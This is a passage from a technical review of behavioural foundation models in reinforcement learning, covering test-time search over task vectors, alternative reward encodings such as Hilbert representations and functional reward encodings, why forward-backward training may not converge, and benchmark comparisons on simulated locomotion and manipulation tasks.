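In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether the policy family contains better policies than the one the formula selects. They had reason to expect so, because projecting the reward onto the features can remove an important part of it, and the data may contain few of the states that earn reward. For example, if one in 100,000 states in the data earns reward, a sample of 50,000 contains none of them about 61% of the time.

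Their first method, ReLA, starts from z_r and adjusts the vector while the agent acts in the environment. It splits the Q-function of a policy into two parts:

Q for r = Q for the projected reward + Q for the part that projection removed.

ReLA estimates the Q-function as the sum of two parts. The pretrained model supplies the first, and a small new network learns the second from observed rewards. ReLA then moves z in the direction that increases this sum. The policy's weights stay frozen, so the search covers a few hundred numbers instead of millions. Touati and Ollivier suggested a similar correction to the Q-function in 2021, without the search over z.

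LoLA, the second method, searches for a vector without a new network. It draws several vectors near the current one, runs each one's policy from the same starting state for 100 or 250 steps, and uses the pretrained model to estimate the return beyond those steps. It then moves towards the vectors that did better than the average of the others. Each run requires resetting the environment to the same state, which is easy in simulation but rarely possible on a real robot.

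Sikchi and colleagues tested four pretrained models on 64 simulated tasks, 45 of them for a humanoid. The search improved on the formula's policy by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. In its first 20 episodes, LoLA gained about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on the humanoid, and it was the only method whose average performance never dropped during the search. ReLA's performance dropped at first on a task where a point moves through a maze. Fine-tuning the whole policy did much worse on the humanoid, destroying the pretrained behaviour within a few steps. The team selected hyperparameters by performance on these same tasks, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

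A further experiment searched the task space for 3 million steps with different rewards. For two of the models, searching offline with the projected reward improved on the formula's policy by about 10–15%. The policy at z_r should already be optimal for the projected reward, so this gain shows that training had not made every policy in the family optimal for its own vector. Searching with the true reward gave better results still, so projecting the reward also introduced error.

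ReLA and LoLA found different vectors that performed similarly on the simpler bodies, as one would expect if many vectors select nearly the same behaviour.

**Searching without new experience.** Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, search using stored data alone. If a policy starts from s₀, the ratio between its share of time in a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data is

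w(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]ᵀ B(s, a).

Weighting the stored rewards by w estimates the policy's return without running the policy. In the two-state world with balanced data, an agent that starts in state 1 and stays there has ratios of 2 for state 1 and 0 for state 2, and one that goes to state 2 has a ratio of 1 for both. If the rewards are 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, the weighted averages are 1 for staying and 2 for going, which are the true returns multiplied by 1 − γ.

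The method starts at the formula's vector and follows the gradient of this estimate. It subtracts the mean reward, forces the ratios to be positive, and penalises vectors that are far from the starting vector or have ratios far from 1. The second penalty keeps the agent near situations that the data cover, but it can also rule out good behaviour. For example, if the rewards are 3 and 1, the estimate for staying is higher by 1. Staying has a penalty of 1 and going has none, so the agent goes if the penalty weight is above 1.

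Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains in navigation, locomotion and humanoid control. These gains have a different source from LoLA's. Before the step that makes it positive, w is a weighted sum of the components of B, so the estimated return depends on the reward only through z_r. Any part of the reward that the projection removed is still missing, whereas ReLA and LoLA use the true reward. The offline search can mainly compensate for imperfectly trained policies, and it has to evaluate them with the same F and B.

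### Learning the task while acting

Standard tests of these models compute the task vector from about 50,000 states with known rewards. Labels are cheap in simulation but may be costly elsewhere, for example when someone has to judge success from images. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, therefore let the agent choose which states to visit. Their method, OpTI-BFM, fits the observed rewards by regression on the features and keeps track of how uncertain the fitted weights w are. Let V be λ times the identity plus the sum of f(s)f(s)ᵀ over the visited states, where f(s) is the feature vector of s and λ is a small constant. The agent then follows the policy with the highest

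xᵀŵ + β √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

where ŵ is the current estimate and x the policy's successor features from the current state. The first term is the expected return. The second is larger for policies that lead to features the agent has rarely seen, and β sets how much this counts.

Suppose an agent has spent ten steps in state 1 of the two-state world, receiving a reward of 1 each time, and has never visited state 2. With f(1) = (1, 0), f(2) = (0, 1) and λ = 1, its estimate is ŵ = (0.91, 0). Staying has successor features (2, 0) and going to state 2 has (1, 1), so the expected returns are 1.82 and 0.91. An agent that relied on this estimate alone would always stay and never learn the reward in state 2. With β = 3, the scores are 3.63 for staying and 4.04 for going, so the agent goes to state 2 and observes its reward.

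Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return lost over n episodes grows no faster than d√n, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features, a reward in their span apart from random noise, bounded features and weights, and an exact search for the best-scoring vector. It also covers only the version that keeps the same vector for a whole episode, although the version that updates at every step learned faster in the experiments.

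Rupf and colleagues built their agent on forward-backward models and tested it on twelve tasks with a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, repeating the experiments with three training seeds. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the policy computed from 50,000 labelled states. LoLA learned more slowly, but it was not designed for this setting, in which it started from an uninformed vector and could not reset the environment.

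The agent can also follow a reward that changes over time. When the walker's target speed rose or fell during a long episode, the standard version adapted poorly because it gave old rewards as much weight as new ones. Gradually discounting the old rewards fixed this, but discounting them too quickly left the agent uncertain and sometimes stuck with poor behaviour.

OpTI-BFM looks for roughly the vector that regression on plentiful data would give. It needs fewer labels than regression, but it doesn't address the main finding of Sikchi and colleagues, that the family may contain a better policy than the one this vector selects.

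### Tasks that B cannot see

No amount of labelled data would help when a task's reward depends on something missing from B's input. In the BFM-Zero policy, B receives only the robot's joint positions and velocities and the position, orientation and movement of its body parts. A reward for raising a shutter depends on the shutter, so the formula can't express the task, as Swaminathan and colleagues point out. The policy may still be able to raise the shutter, since this takes movements it has already learned.

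Each task is a sequence of physical effects, such as placing both palms under the shutter, lifting it, passing through and standing up. A simulator measures how close each attempt comes to producing these effects. The search looks for a sequence of task vectors without using F or B.

Searching the 256-dimensional space directly works poorly because the joints respond strongly to some directions of z and hardly at all to others. Swaminathan and colleagues instead propose a small change Δu to the 29 joint commands and compute a change in z that approximately produces it:

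Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ Δu.

J is the matrix of derivatives of the joint commands with respect to z, and λ prevents very large changes in directions where the joints barely respond. The method simulates 1,024 candidates for 40 control steps, executes the best for 20 steps, and then searches again. The frozen policy still produces every joint command, which preserves its balance and coordination.

The table gives the number of completed runs. Each task had ten runs, first with a single search and then with retries under randomised friction, mass and motor strength.

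| What the search changes | Hurdle | Shutter | Door, carrying a cube | Total | Total with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands, converted to z | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| z directly | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Joint commands, overriding the policy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Retries closed much of the gap between the first two methods, so suitable vectors exist and direct search can often find them with enough attempts. The conversion mostly makes them easier to find. A search limited to the directions of z that the joints respond to, without the rescaling, completed only 9 of 30 runs. Steps of equal length in this space can have very unequal effects on the robot's movements.

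Successful searches averaged one to two and a half minutes, depending on the task, but defining the effects for a task took up to five hours of human work with a language model's help. The search also needs the simulator's full state and the ability to restart from it, so it can't run directly on a real robot. Swaminathan and colleagues used one result, a climb onto a 0.75-metre table, as a demonstration to train a separate policy that relies only on the robot's own sensors. That policy succeeded in 96% of simulated trials with varied tables, dynamics and sensor readings.

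## Other ways to encode a reward function

Other researchers have changed the task space itself, rather than searching for a better vector within it, either by learning different features or by replacing the formula that turns a reward into a vector. Because the forward-backward formula is linear, a task's vector is a single average, the vector for a sum of rewards is the sum of their vectors, and the policy is optimal for the projected reward if F fits well. But the same d features have to describe every task, which Ollivier counts among the fundamental limitations of successor features.

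### Distance as travel time

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, begin with the geometry. They learn a map φ from states to vectors for which

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ = the smallest number of steps from s to g.

A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. In practice, the method uses ordinary d-dimensional space. To train φ, it treats −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ as the value of state s for an agent that receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches g, and fits this value to recorded transitions with the weighted loss from implicit Q-learning.

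They then train a policy for every direction in the space. The task vector z is a random unit vector, and a step from s to s′ earns a reward of (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, which is how far the step moves the agent in direction z. In a row of five rooms, φ can be the room number. The space then has one dimension and two tasks, going right (z = 1) and going left (z = −1).

Most of these rewards cancel along a path. The discounted return is

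−φ(s₀)ᵀz + (1 − γ) [ φ(s₁)ᵀz + γφ(s₂)ᵀz + γ²φ(s₃)ᵀz + … ].

The agent can't change the first term, so the best policy is the one for the state reward φ(s)ᵀz. Park and colleagues also tried the reward (φ(s) − φ̄)ᵀz, where φ̄ is the average of φ over the data, and it did better on new reward functions. By the formula above, both versions have the same optimal policies, unless the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts. Both find the vector for a new reward by linear regression, but the original version fits the reward to single steps and the centered version fits it to positions. If the reward rises steadily from room 1 to room 5, positions fit it perfectly, but steps can't because a step to the right looks the same in every room.

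Because the regression is linear, the vector for a sum of rewards is still the sum of their vectors, and the policy is still optimal for the projected reward if training succeeds. But features that reproduce distances may express few rewards. The room number captures every distance in the row of rooms, but it can't represent a goal in the middle, and neither can the coordinates x and y in a maze.

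Goals need different treatment. To reach a goal g, the agent uses the unit vector from φ(s) towards φ(g) as its task vector and recomputes it at every step, so it turns round if it overshoots. The goal's position φ(g) is fixed, but the task vector depends on where the agent is, unlike in a forward-backward space, where each goal has one fixed task vector, B(g).

Park and colleagues prove that this rule reaches every goal by the shortest route in a deterministic environment if 4ε₁ + ε₂ < 1. Here ε₁ is the largest error in any distance, and ε₂ is the largest gap between the point one unit closer to the goal and the point the agent's chosen step reaches. They show that each step reduces the true distance to the goal by 1, with an error of less than 1. Distances are whole numbers of steps, so the error must be zero. The condition is demanding because every distance must be accurate to within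 a quarter of a step, however long the route.

Some simple environments have no exact map. In a 2 × 2 grid, opposite corners are two steps apart, and each of the other two corners is halfway between them. In ordinary space, two points have only one halfway point, so those other two corners would have to coincide, but they are also two steps apart. A square with sides of length 1 is a reasonable approximation, though its diagonals are 1.41 instead of 2. Moving towards the goal still works on this square, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

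One-way moves cause a larger distortion. In the two-state world, state 2 is one step from state 1 and there is no way back, but the distance between their vectors is the same in both directions. Discounting also shrinks the distances assigned to long routes. At γ = 0.99, routes of 500 and 1,000 steps get distances of about 99 and 100. Park and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe φ as an approximation.

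The distances are still useful for planning. The agent can search stored states for one roughly halfway to the goal, head there first, and repeat the halving to find nearer subgoals. Three rounds of halving raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate in a very large maze from about 22% to between 51% and 59%, depending on the data.

### Features that predict future features

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* whether a much simpler objective could produce good features. They train φ together with a second network that predicts the next state's vector from φ(s) and the action. They repeat this prediction over several recorded actions and compare each result with the vector of the state that actually followed. Learning φ this way requires no policies, rewards or values. It also doesn't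 evaluate actions missing from the data, which forward-backward training has to do.

The prediction is trivial if φ is the same for every state. Jajoo and colleagues prevented complete collapse by computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of φ, but the vectors of different states still became more alike during training. This reduces the range of rewards the features can express. They therefore put all vectors on a sphere of radius √d and added the orthonormality penalty that forward-backward training applies to B. Even a weight of 0.01 on this penalty prevented the problem. They then froze φ, learned successor features and policies for sampled task vectors, and used linear regression to find the vector of a new reward.

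The penalty keeps the features distinct but doesn't make them useful for decisions. On the ring of 12 states, suppose φ consists of the sine and cosine of a single wave. A step forward rotates φ(s) by 30°, so the next vector is perfectly predictable. With two waves around the ring, a step rotates it by 60°, which is just as predictable. Both pairs are orthonormal and have zero loss, but the second gives opposite states the same vector, so an agent tasked with reaching state 0 may stop at state 6. The single wave is the best pair by Ollivier's criterion, but this loss doesn't favour it over two waves.

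Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *TD-JEPA*, predict long-run sums of features instead of the next few vectors. Di Ventura and colleagues write the loss as

‖ G(φ(s), a, z) − φ̄(s′) − γḠ(φ̄(s′), a′, z) ‖²,

where G is the predictor, φ̄ and Ḡ are slowly updated copies, and a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′. G therefore learns the successor features of φ under π_z, using only φ(s) as its description of the current state. At γ = 0 the loss reduces to predicting the next state's vector. At higher γ, φ has to support predictions about the distant future under many policies.

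Training φ and G together reduces the mismatch between two separate objectives, but the features again depend on sampled task vectors and on actions a′ that may be missing from the data. The loss is also zero if φ and G are zero everywhere. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealised version avoids collapsing to this solution if it is initialised properly, and that its encoders capture a low-rank factorisation of the policies' long-run dynamics. The full method has separate encoders for states and tasks.

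### Coarse features first

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, let the features depend on the task. They divide z and B into blocks and compute the blocks in order:

z₁ = E_ρ[ r(s) B₁(s) ]
z₂ = E_ρ[ r(s) B₂(s, z₁) ]
z₃ = E_ρ[ r(s) B₃(s, z₁, z₂) ], and so on.

The first block locates the reward roughly, so later blocks can use features that are more detailed in that region. The experiments used four or eight blocks.

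Suppose there are four equally common states, with 1 and 2 on the left and 3 and 4 on the right. The first feature, B₁, is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. The second, B₂, depends on the sign of z₁. If z₁ is positive, B₂ is √2 in state 1, −√2 in state 2 and 0 on the right. If z₁ is negative, B₂ is √2 in state 3, −√2 in state 4 and 0 on the left. A reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere has the vector (z₁, z₂) ≈ (0.25, 0.35). The reward z₁B₁ + z₂B₂ is then (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which is the original reward minus 0.25 in every state, so the best policy is the same. This works equally well when the reward is in any of the other three states. No two fixed features can do this for all four rewards, because the rewards span three dimensions even when constants are ignored.

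Adding the vectors of two rewards no longer gives the vector of their sum. A reward of 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 3 has the vector (0.25, 0.71), but adding the vectors of the two parts gives (0.25, 1.06). The second result counts the reward in state 3 as if it also favored state 1 over state 2. Even the correct vector doesn't distinguish state 3 from state 4, because the second block describes only the left.

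The first block can also lead the second to the wrong place. If the reward is (3, −3, 1, 1), the average is higher on the right, so z₁ is negative. The second block then finds no difference between states 3 and 4, and the agent goes to one of them although state 1 is the best. (The fixed features (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) also fail here, since they rank state 3 first.)

If F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊, z) reproduces the successor measure exactly, then for every reward r, the policy at its task vector z_r is optimal. The proof is the same as for a forward-backward model, because the model uses the same features at z_r that produced z_r. If F is only the best fit, the policy is still optimal for the projection of r onto the features B(s, z_r), by the argument behind Theorem 14. But those features vary with the reward, and another point in the task space may represent the reward better.

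This encoding also loses some information. In an ordinary forward-backward model, F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r is the value of any policy π_z on reward r. Cetin and colleagues point out that here this holds only at z = z_r. Evaluating another policy requires a new average, E_ρ[r(s)B(s, z)], computed with that policy's features, so comparing many policies on the same reward takes more computation.

They also prove that, with a finite number of states, two blocks can approximate any continuous map from rewards to vectors that sends the zero reward to zero. However, the first block in the proof has one component per state and stores the whole reward. The theorem therefore shows that the second block can apply any nonlinear function to the reward, but not that a short vector can hold enough information about it.

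An exact representation also needs as many dimensions as before, because the rank argument of Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach applies for any fixed z. Cetin and colleagues partly avoid this limit by adding a term m̄(s, z, s₊) to the model, which can be any function that doesn't depend on the action. The agent can ignore this term when choosing an action, so FᵀB only has to represent the difference that the action makes.

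Training is noisier because F and B must receive the same z. An ordinary model can use a different task vector for each transition in a batch, but Cetin and colleagues used one vector for the whole batch. The gains were modest, about 15% on a task where a robot arm had to reach precise positions. Cetin and colleagues found this surprising because the encoding can express much more, and suggested that limited exploration in the data or the simplicity of the environments mattered more.

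### Encoding samples of the reward

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) replaces the formula with a neural network that takes an unordered set of states with their rewards and outputs a probability distribution over task vectors. Training has two stages.

1. Draw a random reward function and evaluate it at two sets of stored states. The encoder turns the first set into a vector z. A decoder receives z and predicts the rewards in the second set. The loss is the squared prediction error plus a penalty on how far the distribution of z departs from a standard Gaussian, which limits how much information z can carry.
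2. Freeze the encoder. Draw more random reward functions, encode them, and train a policy that takes z as an input to maximise the corresponding reward.

The random rewards are an equal mixture of single goals, linear functions of the state and small random neural networks. Completely random functions wouldn't work, because the rewards at some states would give no information about the rewards at others, so no short vector could summarise such a function.

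The decoder minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of the training rewards that share a vector, weighted by how often they occur. The policy trains on the same rewards, so ideally it is optimal for this average. A functional encoding therefore replaces the white-noise prior implicit in a linear projection with a chosen prior.

An encoder with a good prior needs fewer reward samples. Frans and colleagues gave theirs 32 rewards per task, compared with 5,120 for the forward-backward and successor-feature agents in the same tests. But when rewards are sparse, a small random sample may contain no useful information. If the goal region makes up 1% of the data, 32 random states miss it 72% of the time, and every reward in the sample is then the same. The user therefore has to choose the samples with some care.

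The geometry of this space depends on the prior and the encoder's training, not directly on the environment's dynamics. Two goals on opposite sides of a wall may have similar vectors because their reward functions look similar, even though the routes to them are very different. The policy network has to learn that difference separately. The vectors of two goals also need not add up to the vector for both. Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior somewhat ad hoc and describe having to specify one by hand as a limitation. A designer who knows more about future tasks can add suitable reward functions to the mixture without changing the method.

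### Vectors that describe behaviour

Proto successor measures, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2025, represent behaviour instead of rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues write the model as

M(s, a, s₊)/ρ(s₊) = Φ(s, a, s₊)ᵀy + b(s, a, s₊),

where Φ and b are the same for all policies and the vector y identifies the policy.

This structure is easy to see in the two-state world with γ = 0.5. For an agent that starts in state 1, list the discounted visits to staying in state 1, going from 1 to 2, and staying in state 2. An agent that goes at once has visits (0, 1, 1), and one that stays forever has (2, 0, 0). Every policy's visits have the form

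(0, 1, 1) + y·(1, −½, −½), with y between 0 and 2.

Beyond these limits, some visit counts would be negative. For rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the return is r₂ + r₃ + y(r₁ − ½(r₂ + r₃)). The best y is therefore 2 if r₁ is more than half of r₂ + r₃, and 0 if it is less.

Moving along a straight line in this space blends behaviour rather than rewards. At y = 1, the visits are halfway between those of the two policies, and an agent produces them by staying with probability ⅔ at each step. In an exact forward-backward model, the midpoint between two task vectors normally selects a single deterministic policy instead.

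Pretraining evaluates a large family of policies without rewards. Given a new reward, the method then searches for the y that gives the highest return while keeping all visits non-negative. This is a linear programme, but the practical version turns the constraint into a penalty and averages over recorded transitions instead of the true starting states. Rewards still add up in the objective, but the best y for a sum of rewards is not the sum of the best y for each reward. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this description applies only to discrete actions. With continuous actions, the method learns features for universal successor features, so it encodes rewards linearly again.

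*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (InFOM; Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2026) infers its vectors from recorded behaviour. Like the 2023 work on latent intentions, it assumes that people with different aims produced the data, but it learns the intentions instead of starting from a chosen set. An encoder takes one recorded state and action and outputs a distribution over the intention vector z. A second model takes z and the state and action from one step earlier, and predicts which states come later. The method assumes that consecutive steps share an intention, and it limits the information in z with the same kind of Gaussian penalty as functional reward encodings.

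The second model uses flow matching, a technique that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, here of future states. It predicts what people with that intention went on to do in the data, which need not be optimal for any reward of interest. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so z doesn't determine a reward. A single state and action may not reveal the person's aim either. Two people heading for the kitchen and the garage may walk down the same corridor, and their vectors are the same until their routes separate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of consecutive steps may not always capture the original intention.

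The InFOM paper plots the vectors for a robot that picks up a block on the left and puts it down on the right. The InFOM vectors for picking and placing form separate clusters, while the Hilbert and forward-backward vectors for the two phases are mixed together. This shows that InFOM distinguishes phases of a movement. But the whole movement is one task with one reward function, which would be a single point in a latent intention space.

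For a new reward, InFOM trains a new policy on a second dataset that includes rewards, rather than mapping the reward to a vector. For each of many random vectors z, it samples 16 future states and averages their rewards to estimate a Q-value. It then trains a single Q-function towards the higher estimates, and a policy to maximise that Q-function while staying close to the recorded actions. The value under a fixed z is still linear in the reward, but the final policy no longer takes z as an input.

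### Linearity and rewards in pretraining

Di Ventura and colleagues classify methods in two ways. The first is by what they learn: direct methods learn optimal values for each encoded reward, while compositional methods learn something else, such as visits or successor features, and combine it with the reward later. The second is by pretraining, which is pseudo reward-free if it uses made-up rewards and reward-free if it doesn't. Neither classification separates linear from nonlinear encodings. Hilbert representations and functional reward encodings are both direct and pseudo reward-free, but only Hilbert representations are linear. Nonlinear auto-regressive features are in the same class as the ordinary forward-backward model, which is linear.

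| Method | Vector for a new reward | Linear | Rewards in pretraining | At best, optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | Average of rB | Yes | From sampled z | Projection onto B |
| Hilbert representations | Regression on φ | Yes | Goals, then directions | Projection onto φ |
| Latent dynamics prediction | Regression on φ | Yes | None for φ, sampled z for policies | Projection onto φ |
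| TD-JEPA | Regression on φ | Yes | From sampled z | Projection onto φ |
| Auto-regressive features | One average per block | No | From sampled z | Projection onto B(s, z_r) |
| Functional reward encoding | Output of a network | No | Random functions | Average training reward with the same z |
| Proto successor measures, discrete actions | Search over y | No | None | r, among the behaviours represented |
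| InFOM | None | – | None | – |

Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a reward-free method, which avoids made-up rewards in pretraining, must search over policies at the time of use to guarantee an optimal one, because only made-up rewards can link each policy to a task in advance.

They also give an error bound for direct methods. The error in the predicted values is at most ‖r − r̃‖/(1 − γ) plus the prediction error for r̃, where r̃ is the reward with the same vector as r that minimizes this total. Since r is itself one of those rewards, choosing r̃ = r makes the first term zero and leaves the error that the theorem is supposed to bound. The result therefore gives no independent guarantee for a functional encoding. For a linear encoding, the bound based on the projected reward can be calculated from the reward and the features.

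Losing vector addition matters less if the reward functions are available, because the user can add them or their samples and encode the result with little extra computation. It matters more when only the vectors remain, for example if a robot stores task vectors without the original rewards or demonstrations. In a linear space, the robot can combine tasks by adding their vectors with suitable weights. With auto-regressive features or a functional encoding, it would need the original rewards or demonstrations.

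## Whether training yields the promised space, and how well it performs

Each of these methods achieves its best case only if training finds the functions its theorem describes. This is uncertain for a forward-backward model because F both determines the policy π_z, which takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz, and must predict where that policy leads. When F's predictions improve, the policy may change, and the predictions are then wrong for the new policy.

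### Why the usual convergence proof fails

Training is much easier to analyse when the policy is fixed. When the Bellman equation is used to update two estimates of the policy's successor measure, it adds the same current visit to each and multiplies the predicted later visits by γ. The largest gap between the estimates therefore shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, a hundred updates shrink it to less than a 37,000th of its original size. This makes the update a contraction, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it converges to the same answer from any starting point.

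Zheng and colleagues prove that the forward-backward update is not a contraction. They rotate the outputs of a model's F and B in the same way. This leaves every inner product FᵀB unchanged, so the distance between the original and rotated models, measured by these products, is zero. But z is not rotated, so the scores F(s, a, z)ᵀz change, and the two models may choose different actions for the same task vector. After one update their predictions differ, whereas a contraction would have kept the distance at zero.

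The counterexample works partly because FᵀB leaves out the scores that determine the policy. The two-state world shows that a stricter measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. At z = (1, 1), staying in state 1 has F = (4, 0) and going has F = (2, 2), so both actions score 4. Suppose two models differ only by a tiny error in the first of these vectors, which makes one model stay and the other go. Each model then updates its prediction of how much time an agent that stays for one step will spend in state 1, relative to the data. The first gets 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and the second gets 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so a single update turns the tiny gap between them into a gap of 1.

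None of this shows that training can't converge, and in the simplest case it does. Suppose B is fixed, with one component per outcome, and each update sets F exactly. Every z then stands for a single reward r, and weighting the updated predictions by this reward shows what happens to the scores:

new score of (s, a) = r(s) + γ · (highest old score in the next state, on average).

This is value iteration, the standard method for computing optimal values. It is a contraction, so the scores approach the optimal values. Once they are close enough, the policy stops changing unless two actions are exactly tied, and F only has to learn the visits of a fixed policy. In practical training, however, B changes along with F, d is small, and the networks learn about all task vectors at once from samples. Zheng and colleagues describe convergence in that setting as an open problem.

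### Three states and nine dimensions

They also tested whether training reaches an exact solution when the space is large enough to hold one. In their environment, an agent in the first of three states can stay there or move to either of the other two, which have no exit. Each state has three actions, making nine state-action pairs, and they used nine dimensions, so the rank limit did not rule out an exact solution. At every training step they calculated the successor measure of the model's current policy exactly, which removed sampling error. After 10⁵ steps they tested the model on 1,000 random task vectors. For each vector, they recovered the reward it represents and computed the true optimal values.

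The error in the visit ratios M/ρ levelled off at 4×10⁻². The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policies and the learned ones was about 10⁻². A third test checked whether the predicted values changed correctly when each reward was multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The error on this test, called the equivariance error, was about 10⁻⁴. An exact model would have zero error, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that training did not produce an exact model.

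The errors are small, though, so the model found roughly the right space before it stopped improving. By the paper's formula, the first figure adds up squared errors over 81 entries, so a typical entry is off by about 0.02 when the average entry is 1. If the optimal policy always takes one action, a divergence of 0.01 means the learned policy takes that action about 99% of the time.

Some of the remaining error may have causes other than the circular dependence. F has to jump where the best policy changes, and a standard network can only approximate a jump. Zheng and colleagues also trained with a softmax policy, which favors high-scoring actions instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. A softmax agent becomes less random when its reward is scaled up, which changes its visits, so even a perfectly trained softmax model would fail the third test slightly.

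They tested several other explanations for the errors by varying the learning rate and the softmax temperature, replacing their structured matrices with an ordinary network, and trying the temporal-difference loss that practical systems use. They also repeated the experiment on a ring of five states with some random moves. The errors changed in size but never disappeared.

### Modelling only the policy that collected the data

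Zheng and colleagues' alternative, one-step FB, removes the circle with two changes to the code. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action a′ in the loss comes from the data instead of from π_z. The model then describes a single policy, the one that collected the data:

F(s, a)ᵀB(s₊) ≈ M_data(s, a, s₊) / ρ(s₊).

The task vector is still the average of rB, and the agent still takes the action with the highest F(s, a)ᵀz. This score is now the value of taking action a once and then following the data-collecting policy. Taking the highest-scoring action in every state is one step of policy improvement. If the model is exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy, but it may be far from optimal.

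For example, suppose an agent can take a safe path to a reward of 1 or cross a narrow bridge to a reward of 3. Crossing takes two correct moves, and the policy in the data makes each one half the time and otherwise falls off. Ignoring discounting, the model's estimate for the bridge is 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so the agent takes the safe path. The agent would have made both moves correctly, but the estimate is based on the random moves of the policy in the data.

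In exchange, one-step FB has a fixed training target. With enough dimensions, learning F and B amounts to a singular value decomposition of one matrix, which splits the matrix into independent patterns ordered by strength. In the three-state environment, all of one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, and its equivariance error was 5×10⁻⁹.

According to the abstract, one-step FB's errors are 10⁵ times smaller than FB's, but this compares errors on two very different problems. One-step FB has to fit one matrix, while FB has to fit a different matrix for each policy. Zheng and colleagues regard the equivariance error as the one direct comparison between the methods, but it also favours one-step FB, because its F doesn't depend on z and its predicted values are therefore linear in the task vector by construction. Scaling the reward can't cause an error, and adding a constant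 causes one only if the predicted visits don't add up to the right total.

### The first broad benchmark

Large environments have no exact answer to compare with, so researchers measure how well the selected policies perform. In 2023, Touati and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, testing the forward-backward model against ten versions of universal successor features that learned their features differently. One of the 13 tasks was to reach 20 goals in a maze. The others had a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped perform four movements each, such as running or jumping. The models learned from three existing datasets, each recorded by a different exploration algorithm. The researchers computed the task vector from 10,000 states with known rewards for each movement, and directly from the goal in the maze. They ran 403 combinations of method, task and dataset, ten times each.

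Each score is a percentage of the score of offline TD3, a standard algorithm that learned from the same data with the task's rewards. The forward-backward model averaged 81% and Laplacian eigenfunctions 74%. The remaining features did well in some environments and badly in others. Random features, from an untrained network, did surprisingly well on the quadruped tasks, so those tasks are a weak test of which features are good.

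The average gives the maze as much weight as all four walker tasks together. Reporting scores as a percentage of TD3's also makes results look better than they are when the data are poor, because TD3 then does badly too, as it did with one of the quadruped datasets. All the environments were deterministic.

Touati and colleagues offer a reason why features based on long-run visits did better than features based on single steps. A robot barely moves in one time step, so the transition matrix P is close to the identity matrix and its patterns all have nearly the same strength. If two patterns have strengths of 0.99 and 0.90 in P, their strengths in the successor measure at γ = 0.99 are about 50 and 9. The larger gap makes it much easier to determine which pattern a model with few dimensions should keep.

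### Ten domains in 2026

Zheng and colleagues re-implemented several methods and tested them on ten domains. Four came from ExORL, a collection of datasets recorded by exploration algorithms, and six from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals. The ExORL data were five million transitions from an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states, and the OGBench data were one million transitions from a noisy expert. They tuned each method separately for each domain, ran it with eight random seeds (four when the input was images), and averaged the scores from three late points in training.

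Returns are out of 1,000 in the first three rows of the table and out of 250 for the Jaco robot arm. The other rows give success rates in percent. In the intention-conditioned column, the successor-feature policies use φ as their features.

| Domain | Laplacian | Intention-conditioned | Hilbert | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
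| Quadruped | 462 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco | 3 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Large ant maze | 9 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 3 | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Moving a cube | 6 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Scene with several objects | 4 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Moving a cube, from images | – | – | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Scene, from images | – | – | 4 | 13 | 16 |

No method does best in every domain. The intention-conditioned features clearly lead on the walker, and one-step FB clearly leads on the cheetah and the quadruped. Hilbert representations do best on several goal-reaching domains, which is consistent with their being built on distances to goals. Laplacian features, which came second in 2023, trail FB on most of the domains where both were tested. Manipulation is difficult for all the methods, and even the best one moves the cube to its target in fewer than a third of attempts.

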